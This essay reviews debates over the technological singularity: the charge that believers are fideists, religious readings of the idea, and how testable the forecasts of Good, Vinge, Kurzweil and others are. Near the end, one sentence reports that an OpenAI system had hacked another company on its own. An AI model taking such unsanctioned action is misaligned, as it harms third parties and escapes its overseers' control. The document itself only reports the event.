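That leaves the claim that machines of greater intelligence are probably coming. They observe that the study of reasoning began with Aristotle, that hardware is now extremely fast, and that machines still cannot match a mediocre novice at programming, then admit that "this isn't much of an argument". Their stronger argument is that nobody can know such machines are probable without knowing what the greater intelligence would consist in. They looked for an account of it in the writings of believers and found none. They do not count speed as greater intelligence.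 They would not be impressed by aliens who landed and played perfect chess by running a known method on faster hardware, or by a system that could drive every vehicle on Earth.

They conclude that believers in the singularity are fideists, and that fideism, which some people respect in religion, has no place in science and engineering. They do not rule out the singularity, since a fideist may turn out to be right.

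### Whether a weak argument makes a believer a fideist

Much of the accusation depends on the word "fideist." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Alvin Plantinga's definition of fideism as an exclusive or basic reliance on faith, together with a low opinion of reason. Someone who offers Good's argument relies on reason, perhaps badly. A juror persuaded by poor evidence has made a mistake, but we would not say the juror convicted on faith. Commenters in the online discussion *[LINK] Charlie Stross* made this objection, and one began to doubt that Bringsjord knew what "fideist" meant.

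*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, an earlier abstract by Bringsjord and Bringsjord, defined a fideist as someone who recommends belief with no evidence, or even because the evidence points the other way. It called the singularity, if people were to welcome it as religion, "a religious view of the lowest order". The published chapter drops that phrase but widens the definition to include a person with a single weak premise, which would make many ordinary mistakes acts of faith.

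In his reply, which Eden and colleagues print after the chapter, Vernor Vinge does not dispute that some believers are "somewhat fideistic". He thinks that is fine, because without such people among entrepreneurs there would be fewer failures but also fewer innovations. He objects mainly to the choice of grounds. He writes that deduction alone is of little use outside mathematics, and that the combination of reasoning and experiment that science aims for is rarely available for questions about future technology. Planners therefore draw up several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

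Vinge is right that the scheme fits predictions awkwardly. Suppose a health official expects a virus that has not yet evolved to cause a pandemic before 2100. The event is weighty, unseen and temporally removed. She cannot prove that it will happen, and she relies on how often new viruses have caused pandemics before. Her belief fits the scheme only if somebody rewrites it as a deduction with a premise that is only probable. The scheme also grades premises without considering how their uncertainty accumulates. If each of the three steps to superintelligence had a 60 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the argument would count as a weak form of rationalism, although its conclusion would have only about a 22 per cent chance.

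The objection that nobody has said what superhuman intelligence would be is a bigger problem for the critics than for the believers. Vinge describes "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, and says that building a machine that passes a demanding Turing test and then running it at high speed is as definite a goal as passing the test. Bringsjord and his co-authors would call this mere speed, because they want to know which functions the superior mind can compute that people cannot. But a person with a pencil and unlimited paper and time can work through any program that an ordinary computer can run. By their standard, Alan Turing was no more intelligent than anybody else, unless some human minds can compute more than ordinary computers and others cannot.

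Michael Anissimov, a writer on the singularity, replies in the same volume to the idea that minds outdo ordinary computers. He sees no basis for it in decades of cognitive science and thinks it mostly serves an older intuition that people are special. He notes that earlier generations set humans apart from the animals and credited them with immaterial souls. Anissimov slightly misreads the chapter, because Bringsjord and his co-authors need the idea only to be consistent when they deny that the premise is certain. Consistency is not enough for their further claim of reasonable doubt. It is also consistent to suppose that the Sun will go out tomorrow, but nobody reasonably doubts that it will shine. They would need evidence that brains compute in this unusual way, and for this they refer readers to a short article and a book, both from 2003, that Bringsjord wrote with other colleagues.

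Their evidence from observation holds up less well today than their logic. AI systems now hold conversations far beyond a toddler's and write working programs from plain descriptions. Vinge thought at the time that the programming test sounded feasible with the software of 2012. These advances don't make the rest of Good's argument evident, but a critic who repeated the test today could no longer use the same examples.

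The chapter also attacks a bolder claim than Chalmers made. Its version of the argument omits his qualification "absent defeaters" and requires the singularity within a century, whereas he allowed centuries. In the reply to his critics, Chalmers restates his aim as getting people to take the possibility seriously. The charge of fideism hardly applies to people who do only that, but it fits the narrower group who speak of the singularity as settled.

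### The same test applied to cyborgs

In a footnote, Bringsjord and his co-authors set aside the prediction that people will come to exist in non-biological form. They examine only the prediction that there will be smart machines, so their verdict does not automatically apply to superhuman cyborgs.

A superhuman cyborg would be important and, on Kurzweil's dates, is still some way off. It is not as completely unseen as a superintelligent machine was in 2012, because anyone can meet a person with a pacemaker or another device that works as part of the body. But nobody has seen a person go from having such a device to having a mind with superhuman abilities.

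Two of the chapter's arguments lose their force when applied to cyborgs. Even if human minds can do things that ordinary computers can't, a cyborg keeps its neurons and so keeps those abilities. "More intelligent" is also easier to define when tests agreed in advance are used to compare the same person before and after an operation.

Kurzweil's version of the merger, however, needs more premises than superhuman AI alone. He expects superhuman AI to design the connection to the brain, so every doubt about that AI also applies to his cyborg. He must also assume that the connection will work in living tissue and make its owner smarter. Vinge's amplified human requires fewer assumptions, because it might begin with a good interface and no superhuman AI.

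The claim that the resulting person would still be you differs from all of these because no observation could make it evident, though patternism is an argument for it. A person who dismissed such arguments as unnecessary and trusted that the self survives would be a fideist in Plantinga's sense.

### Resurrection by software

In another chapter of Eden and colleagues' volume, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot examines what she calls techno-supernaturalism, the belief that future AI will bring people back as immortal software. Her examples are Kurzweil, Bostrom, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler. She compares their forecasts with passages from Isaiah, Paul and the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides, who taught that God could return souls to their bodies for another long life. These writers promise a digital body in place of the spiritual one promised in scripture.

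Proudfoot's sharpest criticism concerns whether a machine able to resurrect the dead would want to. Tipler identifies God with the "Omega Point", the completion of all finite existence, and says that it will give us immortality because it loves us. Eric Steinhart, one of the editors of the volume, argues that perfected posthumans would feel a moral obligation to simulate lesser civilisations. Proudfoot calls this unjustified anthropomorphism, and notes that many theologians refuse to deduce God's moral attitudes from his perfection. Trends in the price of computing are no evidence of what such a machine would want, so this is where the analogy with religion most weakens the case for calling the singularity a forecast.

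To explain why the belief is attractive, she turns to terror management theory, developed by the psychologists Sheldon Solomon, Jeff Greenberg and Tom Pyszczynski. According to this theory, people are frightened by the knowledge that they will die, and they hold on to beliefs that promise some way of outlasting death. Religions and the prospect of uploading both supply such beliefs.

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen, replying to Proudfoot, agrees that belief in the singularity resembles religion but thinks the resemblance may not need a psychological explanation. He suggests that belief in an afterlife is so common that even atheists absorb it and may be tempted to reinterpret it scientifically, so that it no longer draws people to religion. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Beth Singler's study of thought experiments about the singularity, describes a similar pattern in groups that deride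 religion and aim to perfect human rationality, yet return to religious stories.

Fear of death explains Kurzweil's hopes better than it explains the whole movement. Vinge thought that growing a million times larger might amount to dying, and many writers on superintelligent machines expect a catastrophe. Showing that the fear drives the belief would require evidence, for example that people who fear death more also find the 2045 date more convincing. Proudfoot's criticism of resurrection also does not apply to every cyborg. Heylighen accepts that someone might survive the gradual replacement of body parts by electronics, a possibility that is part of his wider dispute with Proudfoot over identity.

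### Apocalyptic AI

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci (2010) uses the term "Apocalyptic AI" for popular science that promises immortality by uploading and the return of the dead as simulations. He compares its main texts, two books by Moravec and two by Kurzweil, with ancient writings such as 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation.

| | Ancient apocalyptic writing | Apocalyptic AI |
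|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies learn slowly, forget and die |
| What will end it | God, soon and by a fixed plan | Evolution through technology, soon and inevitably |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | Cyberspace |
| The new bodies | Glorified, like those of angels | Mechanical, later virtual |
| The dead | Rise again | Return as replicas |

Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, also find a similar order of events in Revelation and the modern story about technology. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the Earth is destroyed and the New Jerusalem is created. In the modern story, technology makes a paradise on Earth and then replaces biological life.

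The parallels with religious apocalypse are impressive, but such parallels are easy to find. The campaign to eradicate smallpox also had an ancient affliction, a promised victory and a new world to follow, and it succeeded. Unlike religious apocalypse, Kurzweil's and Moravec's predictions include no God and no judgment that separates the righteous from the wicked. Geraci notes that the British engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to become cyborgs by adding computers to their brains while keeping their bodies. Contempt for the body is central to Geraci's comparison, so an enhanced person with a living brain fits it less well than an uploaded mind does.

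Geraci's comparison with Japan is better evidence of religious influence. When Japanese factories first brought in industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for them, and the engineer Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Shinto finds sacred power in rocks and trees as well as people, and Geraci argues that this made it easier to welcome robots as fellow beings. The same machines have inspired a different story in a country with different religions. Japan and the United States also differ in many other ways, so the comparison suggests that religion had an influence but doesn't show how large it was. Another contributor to the symposium, Syed Mustafa Ali, criticises Geraci for leaving out race and colonialism.

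Geraci thinks the religious pattern matters whether or not the predictions are accurate, because it affects what the public expects and what governments fund. He reports that 30 per cent of the robot enthusiasts he surveyed had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, and that Kurzweil spoke before Congress in favour of a nanotechnology programme. He also regards transhumanism, the wider movement to overcome human limits by technology, as religious in function, using David Chidester's definition of religion as working out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. That definition is so broad that it makes almost any serious discussion of superhuman cyborgs religious.

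The Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) goes further, arguing that anyone who asks whether Kurzweil's idea is accurate has misunderstood prophecy, which, like science fiction, reveals what its makers think about human beings. That is a good way to read many predictions, but it doesn't fit Kurzweil well, since he publishes dates and has a bet with Mitch Kapor on one of them. Readers can learn about his hopes from the forecast and still check whether it was right.

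### How an "if" becomes a "when"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to the way writers on future technology begin with a condition, such as "if machines could extend the brain", and go on to a consequence that seems to demand action now. In doing so they treat a possibility as something that is going to happen, without giving any reason to expect it.

The word "when" appears in the subtitles of Kurzweil's books *The Age of Spiritual Machines: When Computers Exceed Human Intelligence*, *The Singularity Is Near: When Humans Transcend Biology* and, in 2024, *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*. Officials have also moved from the possible to the likely. According to Geraci, a 2007 report by the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress discussed the *potential* for a singularity and inferred that it was hard to overestimate nanotechnology's *likely* effects. Geraci also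 lists Nordmann among the critics who fear that such talk distracts from present problems.

Conditional reasoning is still legitimate. People buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, and a government may study superhuman enhancement on a one per cent chance that it will arrive. The mistake is to forget that the chance is small. Chalmers keeps his conclusions conditional, so Nordmann's complaint barely applies to his argument. Kurzweil cites the price curve and competition among firms as reasons for replacing "if" with "when", and the dispute is about whether those reasons are sufficient.

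Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, doubts that Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 are forecasts. Reviewing his 2024 book, she writes that they express "a metaphysical conviction that acceleration itself has ontological necessity". On her reading, Kurzweil believes that progress must speed up by its nature, and the dates follow from that belief. She calls this a secular eschatology, a doctrine of humanity's final destiny without God. As evidence she cites a chapter heading in which Kurzweil announces that diligent people will achieve "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year of life expectancy each year, by around 2030. She also describes a dialogue in which Cassandra, a sceptic Kurzweil invented, asks whether a neural network will exceed all human abilities by 2029, and he answers "Correct."

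A confident tone proves little, since it can accompany good evidence. A better test is whether forecasters change their dates when the evidence changes. Kurzweil's 2005 hardware curve was much steeper than the steady sixteen-month doubling he gave in 2024. From the same starting level in 2023, the slower rate would not reach the old figure for 2045 until about 2060, yet he kept the date. He can answer that better software multiplies the gains from hardware, and he did lower the promised gain in intelligence from a billion-fold to a million-fold. But since he kept the date despite such a large change in its main input, it rests partly on something other than the curve, and Sarosiek's explanation is at least a candidate.

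Her own case also relies on metaphysics. Drawing on a school of thought called biosemiotics, she holds that living bodies interpret signs while machines only process them, that intelligence in the human sense requires interpretation, and that a life that could not end would lose the ground of its meaning. No benchmark could refute these claims. She also says that current language models lack common sense, which is a claim about performance, and whether it is true depends on which models she means. Much of the disagreement here is philosophical on both sides, as Fisher and Severini found for the wider debate about AI.

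### Whether origins discredit a belief

Even if Proudfoot and Geraci are right that people took up the singularity because it offered what heaven used to offer, it does not follow that the singularity is false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe grew from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted his idea because it sounded like the Creation. Astronomers later accepted a hot, dense beginning because they had measured the radiation it left behind, and that measurement did not depend on where the idea came from. Proudfoot herself thinks her explanation no more falsifies the singularity than it does the claims of religion.

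The origins of a belief do affect how much weight to give a person's confidence in it. If someone would believe in the merger whether or not the evidence favoured it, the firmness of that belief is not evidence for it, and neither is the number of people who share it. The arguments have to be judged on their merits. Kurzweil was born in 1948, so his own survival may depend on whether his prediction about longevity by around 2030 is right. This is a good reason to check his evidence about ageing with particular care, rather than dismiss it unchecked.

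The discount is therefore larger for some of his claims than for others. His claim about capability has support that anyone can examine without sharing his hopes, including a measured price curve and Good's feedback argument, which did not promise eternal life. His dates have less support of this kind because they depend on judgements about thresholds and on a trust in acceleration that goes beyond the curve. His claim that the person survives the merger has the least support independent of the wish for it to be true, and the religious explanation is most useful there.

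A believer can also distinguish the singularity from religion. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011, updated May 2026), Cannon agrees with the writer Matthew Bailey that the singularity is not in itself a religion, though it is compatible with religious views.

### The charge against confident disbelief

People who are sure that no superhuman machine or cyborg will ever exist may have motives of their own. Chaisson, writing in Eden and colleagues' volume, remarks that merging humans with machines is bound to be an emotional topic because it may dethrone humanity from its place in the cosmos. Belief in human uniqueness can be as comforting as belief in uploading. Anissimov's complaint about human exceptionalism in effect accuses the skeptics of fideism, the same charge made against believers in the Singularity.

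Some disbelief also rests on weak grounds. When Bringsjord and his co-authors called human-level AI highly unlikely, their main evidence was that centuries of effort had not yet produced it. Like Kurzweil's argument, this extrapolates from the past, and it came just before a period of rapid progress. Modis's chapter *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* rests on his conviction that all growth follows an S-curve. Even if it does, the shape alone doesn't show how high the ceiling is. A reader could find in Modis a belief that growth must slow down, much as Sarosiek finds in Kurzweil a belief that it must accelerate.

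Some sceptical claims need less evidence than the forecasts they question. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 requires human-level AI, then superhuman AI, then a safe connection to the cortex, then a million-fold gain, all by that year. A sceptic needs no rival theory of history, because the forecast fails if any step does. Thorstad's position in *Against the singularity hypothesis* is similarly easy to defend. He argues that the growth assumptions lack support, and he can change his mind if support appears.

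Someone who says that superhuman minds will never exist, however, needs a positive reason, such as a limit on intelligence not far above the human level, because the claim covers every method and every century. Walsh takes the idea of limits seriously but sees no reason to think that we are close to one.

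## Can the claim be tested, and how have its dates fared?

A forecast with several steps fails if any one of them does. How easily a judge can tell whether a step has failed depends largely on how the forecaster words the claim.

### What makes a forecast testable

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of early AI forecasts, cites this prediction as a sign of the field's over-optimism. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Nobody disputes that Simon was wrong, because he named a definite event and a date, and the rules of chess determine whether a computer has won.

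A good forecast also needs to explain what would cause the predicted event, because a prediction can come true by accident. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2019 people would hold most of their meetings remotely. They did not, but many did a year later because of a pandemic, which played no part in his reasoning. A causal explanation also lets people check the early steps before the final date arrives.

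If most people who made similar predictions "within twenty years" were wrong, the next person to make one should explain what has changed. Forecasters who give a probability show how confident they are and let others compare them over many questions. They should openly revise the date or the probability when new evidence arrives.

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that run to 2050. He grades them himself each year, starting with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019).

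The table applies the seven conditions to the four main versions of the singularity claim.

| Condition | Good | Vinge | Chalmers | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined event | A machine that outdoes everyone at every intellectual task | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any of four routes | Machines beyond the cleverest human, with no agreed measure | Clear for 2029; a million-fold gain with no unit for 2045 |
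| Date | 1978, then by 2000, then about 1994 | 2005 to 2030 | Within centuries | 2029 and 2045 |
| Way to tell | None given | None, but he lists signs to watch for | Behaviour, with no set test | A bet with agreed rules for 2029; none for 2045 |
| Causal account | Machines design better machines | Better hardware, then feedback | Feedback, argued premise by premise | Successive computing technologies, then AI-designed links to the brain |
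| Past predictions | Not used | Admits that enthusiasts had said the same for thirty years | Relies mainly on evolution as a precedent | Grades his own earlier forecasts |
| Probability | "More probable than not" | Would be "surprised" outside his range | None for the whole argument | None for 2045 |
| Revision | Moved his date several times | Said what would count against him | Little to revise | Kept both dates while his hardware trend slowed |

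I. J. Good does surprisingly well here, considering that his forecast failed. Chalmers does worst on dates, but he was trying to show what would follow under certain conditions, not when it would happen. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) separates such conditional claims, which it calls scenarios, from other kinds of AI prediction. One scenario is that if human-level AI were cheap and easily copied, it would cause mass unemployment. Nobody can fully test a scenario until its condition is met.

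### Three questions for a judge in 2045

"Superhuman cyborgs by 2045" could mean one extraordinary patient or a changed species. A judge could settle these three questions instead:

1. By 31 December 2045, will a published trial show that at least 20 healthy adults with a device connected to their brains outscored every one of 1,000 highly able unaided people, on tests that the organisers fixed in advance?
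2. In that trial, will the same 20 adults also outscore equally able people who used the same software through a screen and keyboard?
3. By the same date, will at least a million people be living with such a device?

The numbers are arbitrary, and others would do as long as everyone knows them beforehand. The second question is needed because a person with a telephone can already outperform unaided people on many tests. If the implant adds nothing to what the same software does on a screen, the gain comes from the software rather than the merger. The third question reflects Kurzweil's use of "we". None of the questions measures his million-fold gain, because nobody has said what to count. They also don't address whether the person survived the operation in the philosophical sense.

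A judge can grade the answers with the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. A forecaster who gave the first question a 95 per cent chance of yes would score (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 if the answer was yes and (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025 if it was no.

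| Probability given | Score if yes | Score if no | Average score if the real chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 2% | 0.9604 | 0.0004 | 0.19 |

The last column shows why statisticians like this score. If the real chance is 20 per cent, forecasters get the best average score by saying 20 per cent, and exaggerating in either direction makes it worse. But the score on a single question is weak evidence of skill. An overconfident sceptic who said 2 per cent would beat the careful forecaster whenever the answer was no, which would happen four times out of five. To tell skill from luck, a judge needs many forecasts by the same person.

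### Three prophets and their dates

Fisher and Severini see the American historian Henry Adams as a forerunner of the singularity idea. In 1904 he derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal production doubled. Five years later he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

In his 1909 essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Adams supposed that the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the phase before it. If the mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, an electrical phase would last about 17 years and a final phase about four, and thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran until 2000, the next two would last 20 years and about four and a half, and thought would reach its limit around 2025.

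Adams's rule gives different results in different units. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the electrical phase lasts 17 years when calculated in years but five years when calculated in months. Both of his dates have passed without progress becoming infinite. Several technology executives did announce the singularity in 2026, a year after his later date, but that mostly shows how much a loosely defined event helps a forecaster.

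Good gave four dates in eleven years, which Muehlhauser traced to their sources. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until between about 1972 and 1989, provided that it came within a century at all. In 1962 he put the intelligence explosion in 1978 and the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the century, and in 1970 he expected one around 1994, plus or minus ten years. All these dates have passed. Since "more probable than not" means above 50 per cent, his 1965 forecast has a Brier score worse than 0.25.

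Vinge's forecast is still unresolved. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, he predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, so by 2023. Because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, Vinge added calendar years, the latest of which was 2030. In 2023, machines surpassed people at chess and many other narrow tasks, but none surpassed the best humans across the board. The means might have existed without anyone using them, but nobody could test that.

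Vinge also gave signs to watch for. If the singularity was coming, automation would take over higher and higher levels of work until true technological unemployment arrived, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. If it was not coming, hardware would level off in the early 2000s. Programs now write software and draft contracts, but automation has not caused mass unemployment. Hardware kept improving, though more slowly than Kurzweil expected in 2005. So the signs favour Vinge's forecast over the alternative he described, in which machines stall, but they are weak evidence about 2030 in particular.

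The wider record of AI forecasts is poor, but not as absurd as its reputation. Simon notoriously said in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage he expected people to keep the advantage in several kinds of work. *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, had promised average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42 per cent said machines would take more than fifty years to reach the adult human level. The other 59 per cent (the figures are rounded) gave dates up to 2022, all of which have passed.

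People who expected humans and machines to form a partnership also struggled to predict when it would happen. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a "man-computer symbiosis", in which people would set the goals and computers would do the routine mental work. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much militarily important thinking before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or 500, an honest range but too wide to be of much use for planning.

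### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil's forecasts are easier to judge than those of most writers on the singularity. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* makes predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded his own predictions for 2009, counting 115 of 147 as entirely correct and another 12 as essentially correct, a total of 86 per cent.

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the classification of AI predictions above, recruited volunteers to check Kurzweil's predictions. He published the results for 2009 in *Assessing Kurzweil* on the discussion site LessWrong, and repeated the check for 2019 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. The technology news site Slashdot reported the percentages from the second round.

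| Grading | Right | In between | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, by Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009, by volunteers | About a third | About a third | About a third |
| 2019, by volunteers | 12% | 37% | 52% |

For 2019, "in between" covers the statements that volunteers marked weakly true (12 per cent), weakly false (15 per cent) or undecidable (10 per cent). One of the clear failures was the prediction that three-dimensional telephone calls would be so realistic that a person could mistake the caller for someone in the room.

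Some of the disagreement over Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 is about what words mean. He had predicted that people would typically carry a dozen computers. He defended this by counting each processing core as a computer, noting that a single chip was beginning to contain two, four or eight cores. A commenter replied that hardly anybody else used "computer" that way.

Counting the predictions is also difficult. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. The volunteers treated that as two predictions, one false and one true, so a mistaken forecast about roads was scored as half right. *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the engineers' institute IEEE, also set out to check his record in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, and concluded that scoring it was difficult and contentious.

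The independent gradings have their own weaknesses. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told the second group of volunteers to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. That rule inflates Kurzweil's score. Vague wording probably lowers it, because a reader who misunderstands a prediction is more likely to mark it false. The biggest weakness is that nobody asked other well-informed people in 1999 to answer the same 105 questions. Without that comparison, a score of 12 or 24 per cent cannot show whether Kurzweil forecasts better than his contemporaries.

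Kurzweil's forecasts were less accurate over twenty years than over ten, and 2045 was forty years away when he first published his forecast for it. One commenter who had helped with the earlier grading thought that he overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, and that his forecasts about software were much better. For example, speech recognition and live translation arrived, although some of it only just in time, while computers made from carbon nanotubes did not. Another commenter said that in the 1980s Kurzweil gave 1998 as the year a computer would beat the best human at chess, and missed by one year. If that pattern holds, readers have more reason to trust his date for human-level AI than his date for the cyborg, which depends on hardware inside living tissue.

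Kurzweil's defenders sometimes say that he gets the events right and the timing wrong. If everything comes ten years late, the merger moves to 2055. If change takes twice as long as he expects, counting from 2005, it moves to 2085. Either could be true. But Kurzweil says in his talks that he began studying trends because technology firms usually fail through bad timing, not because they cannot build what they intended. By that standard, a forecast that gets everything right except the date misses the part he considered most useful.

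### Sceptics with dates

Sceptics make fewer dated predictions, so fewer of theirs can be checked. Modis is an exception. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use in the United States and projected that it would level off at about 72 per cent of the population. In 2025 Fisher and Severini put the figure at around 92 per cent and still rising. They fairly add that Modis had called his ceiling notional and had accepted that later data might move it. An S-curve suits internet use better than most things, because a share of the population cannot exceed 100 per cent. Modis is a practised curve-fitter and still missed this ceiling by about 20 points, so his ceilings for computing and for the whole of human progress deserve at least as much doubt as Kurzweil's exponentials.

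Michael Shermer, who founded *Skeptic* magazine, made two forecasts in *In the Year 9595* (Shermer, 2012). He wrote that AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence, because neuroscientists had the complete wiring diagram of a roundworm and still could not say how it "thinks". He then joked that the singularity was ten years away and always would be. Only the first forecast can be proved wrong, because the second has no fixed date. Shermer's reason for the first has weakened, because engineers have since built far more capable systems without first explaining the roundworm.

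Shermer also distrusts prophets who expect the greatest event in history to happen in their own lifetimes. Good would have been 61 in 1978, and Kurzweil, who hopes to live well past 97, would be that age in 2045. Adams doesn't fit, because he would have been 187 in 2025. A better-supported reason for suspicion is how far ahead forecasters set their dates. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that 15 to 25 years ahead was the most common answer, from experts and laypeople alike. Such a date is near enough to be exciting but too far off to be checked soon. Kurzweil is less open to this objection than most, because he has kept to 2045 since 2005.

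### Multiplying the steps

Few of these writers say how likely they think the singularity is. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen suggested a way to work it out. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divides the claim into three steps: (A) people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years; (B) those computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves; and (C) the world changes beyond recognition. If each step requires the one before, then

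p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B)

Nielsen asks what range of probabilities a reasonable person could assign to each step, rather than defending a single value, given how little anyone understands about brains or intelligence. Assigning the first step a probability of 0.01 would mean claiming some deep insight into why machines cannot think, and assigning it 0.99 would mean claiming equal insight into why no obstacle will appear. People tend to claim such insight too readily. In a 1960 experiment, subjects who were completely certain that they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time.

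| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A: human-level computers within 100 years | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B: rapid self-improvement, given A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C: a transformed world, given B | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All three | 0.002 to 0.73 | 0.012 to 0.51 |

He concludes that a moderate person should put the probability of the singularity between 1 and 50 per cent, and that even the most stubborn reasonable sceptic should still give it one chance in 500. He considers that too high to dismiss for an event that would end the human era.

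The method's main virtue is that it makes people show their reasoning, but its faults can bias the result in either direction. Nielsen's chain covers only computers, whereas Vinge listed other routes, including enhanced people, and each additional route should raise the final probability. Dividing a claim into more steps usually lowers it, because people hesitate to put any single step close to 1. The ranges also depend on Nielsen's judgment of whom he could take seriously. AI has advanced so far since 2011 that a sceptic would now find 0.1 much harder to defend for the first step.

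The same calculation works for the first of the three cyborg questions. Suppose someone gives an 80 per cent chance to human-level AI by 2035, then a 50 per cent chance that it produces a workable design for a brain link by 2040. They then give a 30 per cent chance that doctors and regulators allow the link in healthy adults by 2045, and a 30 per cent chance that it lifts those adults above every unaided person in the trial. The product is 3.6 per cent. Raising each of the last two figures to 60 per cent makes it 14.4 per cent, while certainty about the first step would raise it only to 4.5 per cent. These inputs are only an illustration, but the result is much more sensitive to the steps that involve bodies than to the remaining doubt about AI.

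### What experts and forecasting sites are asked

Surveys average many people's guesses, but the result depends heavily on how the question is worded. The Bulgarian news site Vesti, in a report on Altman's claim about the singularity, cites a survey of 2,778 specialists that gave a 50 per cent chance of AI outperforming people at every task by 2047. AI Impacts, which ran the survey in 2023, asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. It also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation completely. Although the two questions mean nearly the same thing, the 50 per cent date for the second was 2116, 69 years later.

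Survey results also depend on who responds. Fisher and Severini examined the older surveys that Bostrom used when he argued in 2014 that human-level machines were likely by the middle of the century. In the more recent of them, only 31 per cent of those invited replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's organisers had run. People who attend a conference on advanced AI probably think it more likely than people who don't. Fisher and Severini suspect that the survey fed ideas about the singularity back to Bostrom with a new appearance of scientific authority.

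The forecasting site Metaculus avoids some of this vagueness by publishing the conditions for settling each question. The forecasts that Kurzweil cites (2029 as of May 2022, and later as early as 2026) appear to come from a question about "weakly general" AI. It requires one system to pass a fairly easy kind of Turing test, score well on a school mathematics exam and a test of ambiguous pronouns, and learn an old video game within about 100 hours of play. These conditions are easy to check, but a system could meet all of them without being able to run a laboratory, let alone design an implant. A Metaculus date for weakly general AI is therefore weak support for Kurzweil's 2029 and almost none for 2045. The survey of specialists is also little help with 2045, because its questions were about machines that replace workers, not people who merge with machines.

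### Has the singularity already begun?

In 2026 several executives said that the singularity had begun or that human-level AI had arrived. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* lists their statements chronologically. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia said in March that human-level AI had effectively arrived already. In May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk posted on 22 July that we were in the singularity, and Altman said much the same on a podcast released three days later. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) noted that Altman spoke days after his company's technology had hacked another company on its own.

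These are four different claims. Huang was talking about human-level AI, which most writers treat as a stage before the singularity, and he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Hassabis's reference to foothills implies that the singularity is still ahead, and he described current AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Altman was more cautious in his June 2025 essay than on his podcast. He wrote of a "larval version" of self-improvement and denied that it amounted to a system rewriting its own code unaided.

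Whether the singularity has begun depends on the definition. By Kurzweil's, it has not, because nobody has merged with an AI, and he still says 2045. Vinge's requires an intelligence greater than ours. Good's loop requires machines that design better machines with little human help, and Shivam argues that this can in principle be checked, since a system is either doing it or not. Altman's word "larval" suggests the answer may be a matter of degree, so a judge would need a measure and a threshold as well as a definition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that none of the executives has defined what they mean. His objection is fair, because a claim without a definition fails the first condition of a forecast, even when the forecaster says the event has already happened.

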